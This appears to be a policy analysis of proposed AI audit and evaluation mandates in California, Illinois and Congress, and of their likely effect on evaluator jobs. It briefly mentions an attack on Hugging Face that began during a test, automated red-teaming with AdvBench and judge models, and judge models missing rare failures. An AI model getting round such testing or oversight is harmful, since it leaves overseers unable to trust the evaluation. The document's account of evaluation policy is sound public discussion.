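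The 85-page report emphasizes that auditors should produce accurate risk assessments and avoid "regulatory theater", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the report recommends that the state be able to revoke the licence of an organisation that isn't independent or expert enough, and that it consider assigning evaluators to developers so that companies no longer hire their own. The article also quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers.

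Another recommendation could discourage thorough audits. The report proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing programme called CalCompute. With a 10% surcharge, for example, a company would pay $2.2 million more for a thorough $3 million audit than for a $1 million one, instead of $2 million more. A tax on developers' revenue would raise the money without making careful evaluation more expensive.

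None of this is binding. The legislature, which returns on December 7, would have to pass new laws, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, would then carry them out. Becerra supported funding CalCompute during his campaign, but that is little evidence of his view on mandatory audits.

### Proposals in Congress

The main federal proposal on audits is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026 with members of both parties. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's requirements as independent audits, model cards, risk-management frameworks, incident reports and continuing assessments. These requirements would vary with developer size.

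As introduced, the bill would also have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Depending on how courts read the word "new", this might have stopped Illinois's audits before they began. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a rewrite in which the federal rules would be a minimum and stricter state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text had not appeared.

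A federal floor would let Illinois keep its annual audits and California add continuous testing, whereas under a federal ceiling the content of audits in every state would depend on what Congress could agree on. Ted Lieu, who joins the Democratic leadership in the House in January, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would also set a federal floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). His separate AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order a shutdown after certain incidents, but only those that occur outside red-teaming or other structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, so the act might not have covered it.

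Another bill would have government employees evaluate models. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports his view that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and the developer could release the model if the agency missed its deadline. This short deadline would encourage the agency to automate as much of the review as it could.

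It is hard to predict whether any of these bills will pass. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects them to press for laws on frontier model safety, with some Republican support. But Trump remains president and has preferred voluntary measures. Lau, Frame and colleagues, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), think the states may move faster than Congress.

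### Why a mandate can create work that automation doesn't remove

Better models don't reduce the demand for outside auditors if the law requires someone who can be held responsible. Under AB 1405, the clearest example, a registered auditor can lose its registration, be investigated or face a case brought by the attorney general. A model has no registration to lose, so an organisation has to sign the statement and bear the consequences of a mistake.

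This preserves the need for an auditor's signature much more than it preserves the hours of work behind it. An auditor can sign after six months of investigation or after an afternoon with a model-written summary. The amount of work depends on what the law requires the auditor to establish and how likely someone is to discover poor work later.

A rule might require only "adversarial testing by an independent party". An outside firm could meet it by sending the model the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, having a judge model mark the replies, and issuing a report the same day, although such a test often misses rare failures. A laboratory trial with novices could also meet the rule, but it can take more than a year. A company that only wants to satisfy the rule will prefer the one-day test.

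Choosing the one-day test would be the kind of minimum compliance that Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns about. According to Jefferson Public Radio, he and his colleagues wrote guidelines for policymakers under which evaluators need expertise in subjects from privacy and mental health to cybersecurity and physical safety, and should examine the company's internal incentives as well as the technology. A law that required all this would create jobs for many kinds of specialist, but none of the rules in the table comes close.

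Audits of hiring tools can be narrow. In 2021 New York City passed a law on audits of automated hiring tools, and its guidelines deal with racial and gender bias in hiring and promotion. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) mentions a 2020 audit of the hiring firm Pymetrics, which found that its system selected roughly equal proportions of men and women and of different racial groups. The audit didn't show that the system picked the most qualified candidates. A program can compare selection rates in seconds, but finding out whether the system picks good employees would take people months of following up on the candidates it chose and those it rejected.

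Doing only the legal minimum can still be useful. A company that has never compared selection rates may learn something by doing it, and a developer that knows an outsider will check its records has a reason to keep them properly. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge their quality. Sharing results would make a one-day audit more embarrassing, provided the published summary described the method in enough detail, and would create work for the evaluators who read the reports.

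More laws won't necessarily mean more audits. Under SB 813, the California agency must avoid duplicate obligations where it can, for instance by accepting an audit a company commissioned under a similar requirement. Illinois's law also has provisions for coordinating with other regimes. One audit could therefore satisfy several states, which would save developers money but limit the number of jobs.

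### How much testing would have to grow

Whether a mandate keeps people employed depends on how fast the volume of testing grows compared with how much of it software takes over. Suppose testing takes *V* hours of human work and software takes over a share *a* of it. People then do (1 − *a*)*V* hours. Their hours stay level only if the volume of testing grows by a factor of:

1 / (1 − *a*)

The volume would have to grow fivefold at 80% automation and twentyfold at 95%. These percentages are illustrative and don't come from measurements of any evaluator.

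The formula assumes that nobody checks the automated part. If people recheck a share *c* of it at the same speed as before, they work (1 − *a* + *ac*)*V* hours, and the required growth is 1 / (1 − *a* + *ac*). The table compares the two cases, using *c* = 0.1 in the right-hand column.

| Share of hours automated | Growth needed with no checking | Growth needed if people recheck a tenth |
|---|---|---|
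| 50% | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 3.6 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 6.9 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times |

With checking, the required growth never exceeds 10 times, however much of the work software does. A law requiring people to read a fixed share of transcripts would therefore protect more work than one requiring only a signature. It would also address the reliability problem, since reading a random sample is one of the few ways to find out what a judge missed.

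The amount of human work also depends on how often the law requires testing. California's proposal for continuous testing could greatly increase the volume. If a developer moved from one audit a year to one of the same size every month, it would do 12 times as much testing. With 80% of that work automated, human hours would still rise, but with 95% automated they would rise only if people rechecked some of the work.

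The volume of testing has already grown enormously, but much of the growth is in work that people would never have done. Models did most of the reading in Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.8, for example, but they didn't take that work from people. Without models, Anthropic would have produced far fewer transcripts, and its experts might have spent just as long reading them. The formula is most useful for work that people already do by hand, such as writing attacks or scoring answers.

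### How many jobs a mandate might create

The laws cover few companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, described its target as the handful of companies developing the most advanced models. The White House accord has six signatories, which gives a rough idea of the number. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI uses six people for four months, or two person-years of work. If each of the six companies bought one project of that size every year, the work would support about 12 full-time jobs. If each had six evaluators year-round, as METR now has at Anthropic, the number would be 36.

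These figures leave out the evaluators' managers and engineers, the developers' staff who prepare evidence, and any evaluators beyond the first (OpenAI has agreed to four). Even so, frontier audits seem likely to create only dozens or hundreds of specialist jobs. Creating many thousands would require rules covering the banks, hospitals and employers that use AI, which the laws on frontier models don't cover.

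Spending on evaluation can also rise without much effect on employment. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) cites the $400,000 of free model use in METR's Hugging Face investigation. If the three investigators each worked six eight-hour days at $150 an hour, the rate METR paid software developers in its studies, their time would have cost about $21,600. The computing was worth more than 18 times as much. Writing the report took extra time, so the true ratio is lower, but an evaluator with a much larger budget may spend most of it on computing.

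A law that makes developers buy audits may not bring extra money to every evaluator. METR takes no payment from AI companies, so the law would not fund its staff unless the money went through a common fund. Commercial firms such as Faculty, which Anthropic already pays, would benefit sooner.

### Which evaluation jobs are growing

Job growth is clearest among evaluators who work inside developers. METR's and Apollo's teams both began this autumn, and the OpenAI agreements added work for Transluce and Goodfire. Companies created these positions through voluntary pledges after a serious incident. No law yet requires the positions, so companies could end them, or expand them if California makes continuous outside testing compulsory.

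Demand also seems to be growing for people who can build harder tests. Chris Canal, chief executive of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. Cisco built its own benchmark because it had no better way to measure its new security models. Old tests become less informative as models improve, so this work should continue for as long as models keep improving, although models may do more of it themselves.

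Evaluators' working conditions limit this growth in jobs. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to it with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. A team with three days can't recruit specialists or run a trial with human participants, so short deadlines favour tests that software can finish in time. Job growth therefore depends partly on whether the law gives evaluators enough time as well as access.

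Compliance auditing should grow from 2028, when Illinois's requirement begins, but no audits have been done under the law yet. Semafor reported in 2023 that only a handful of reputable firms audited AI. Academic researchers and industry figures founded the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors that year to develop a code of conduct, training and eventually certification. California's registry could give the occupation the formal status the association wanted, and the registry's public list will at least show how many auditors there are.

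The position of contract red-teamers, who write attacks by hand for an hourly or per-task fee, is much less clear. Attacker models now do a lot of this work, and the laws give them no special protection. Payments in research studies give only a loose idea of what the work is worth. *ABC-Bench* paid biologists $200 for a task of up to five hours, or at least $40 an hour. The 2025 prompt-injection contest had a $40,000 prize pool and 464 participants, which averages $86 per person, or about 15 cents per attempt. Most participants earn nothing, and people may enter to learn or to build a reputation, so neither average is a typical wage.

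Available data can't show whether automation is replacing contract red-teamers or letting the same people test more models. Official US employment statistics have no separate category for AI evaluators or red-teamers, and developers rarely state in their system cards how many contractors took part in a test, what they earned or how long they worked. Illinois's audit summaries could supply part of the missing data from 2028 if auditors reported the hours people worked and the share of the testing that software did.
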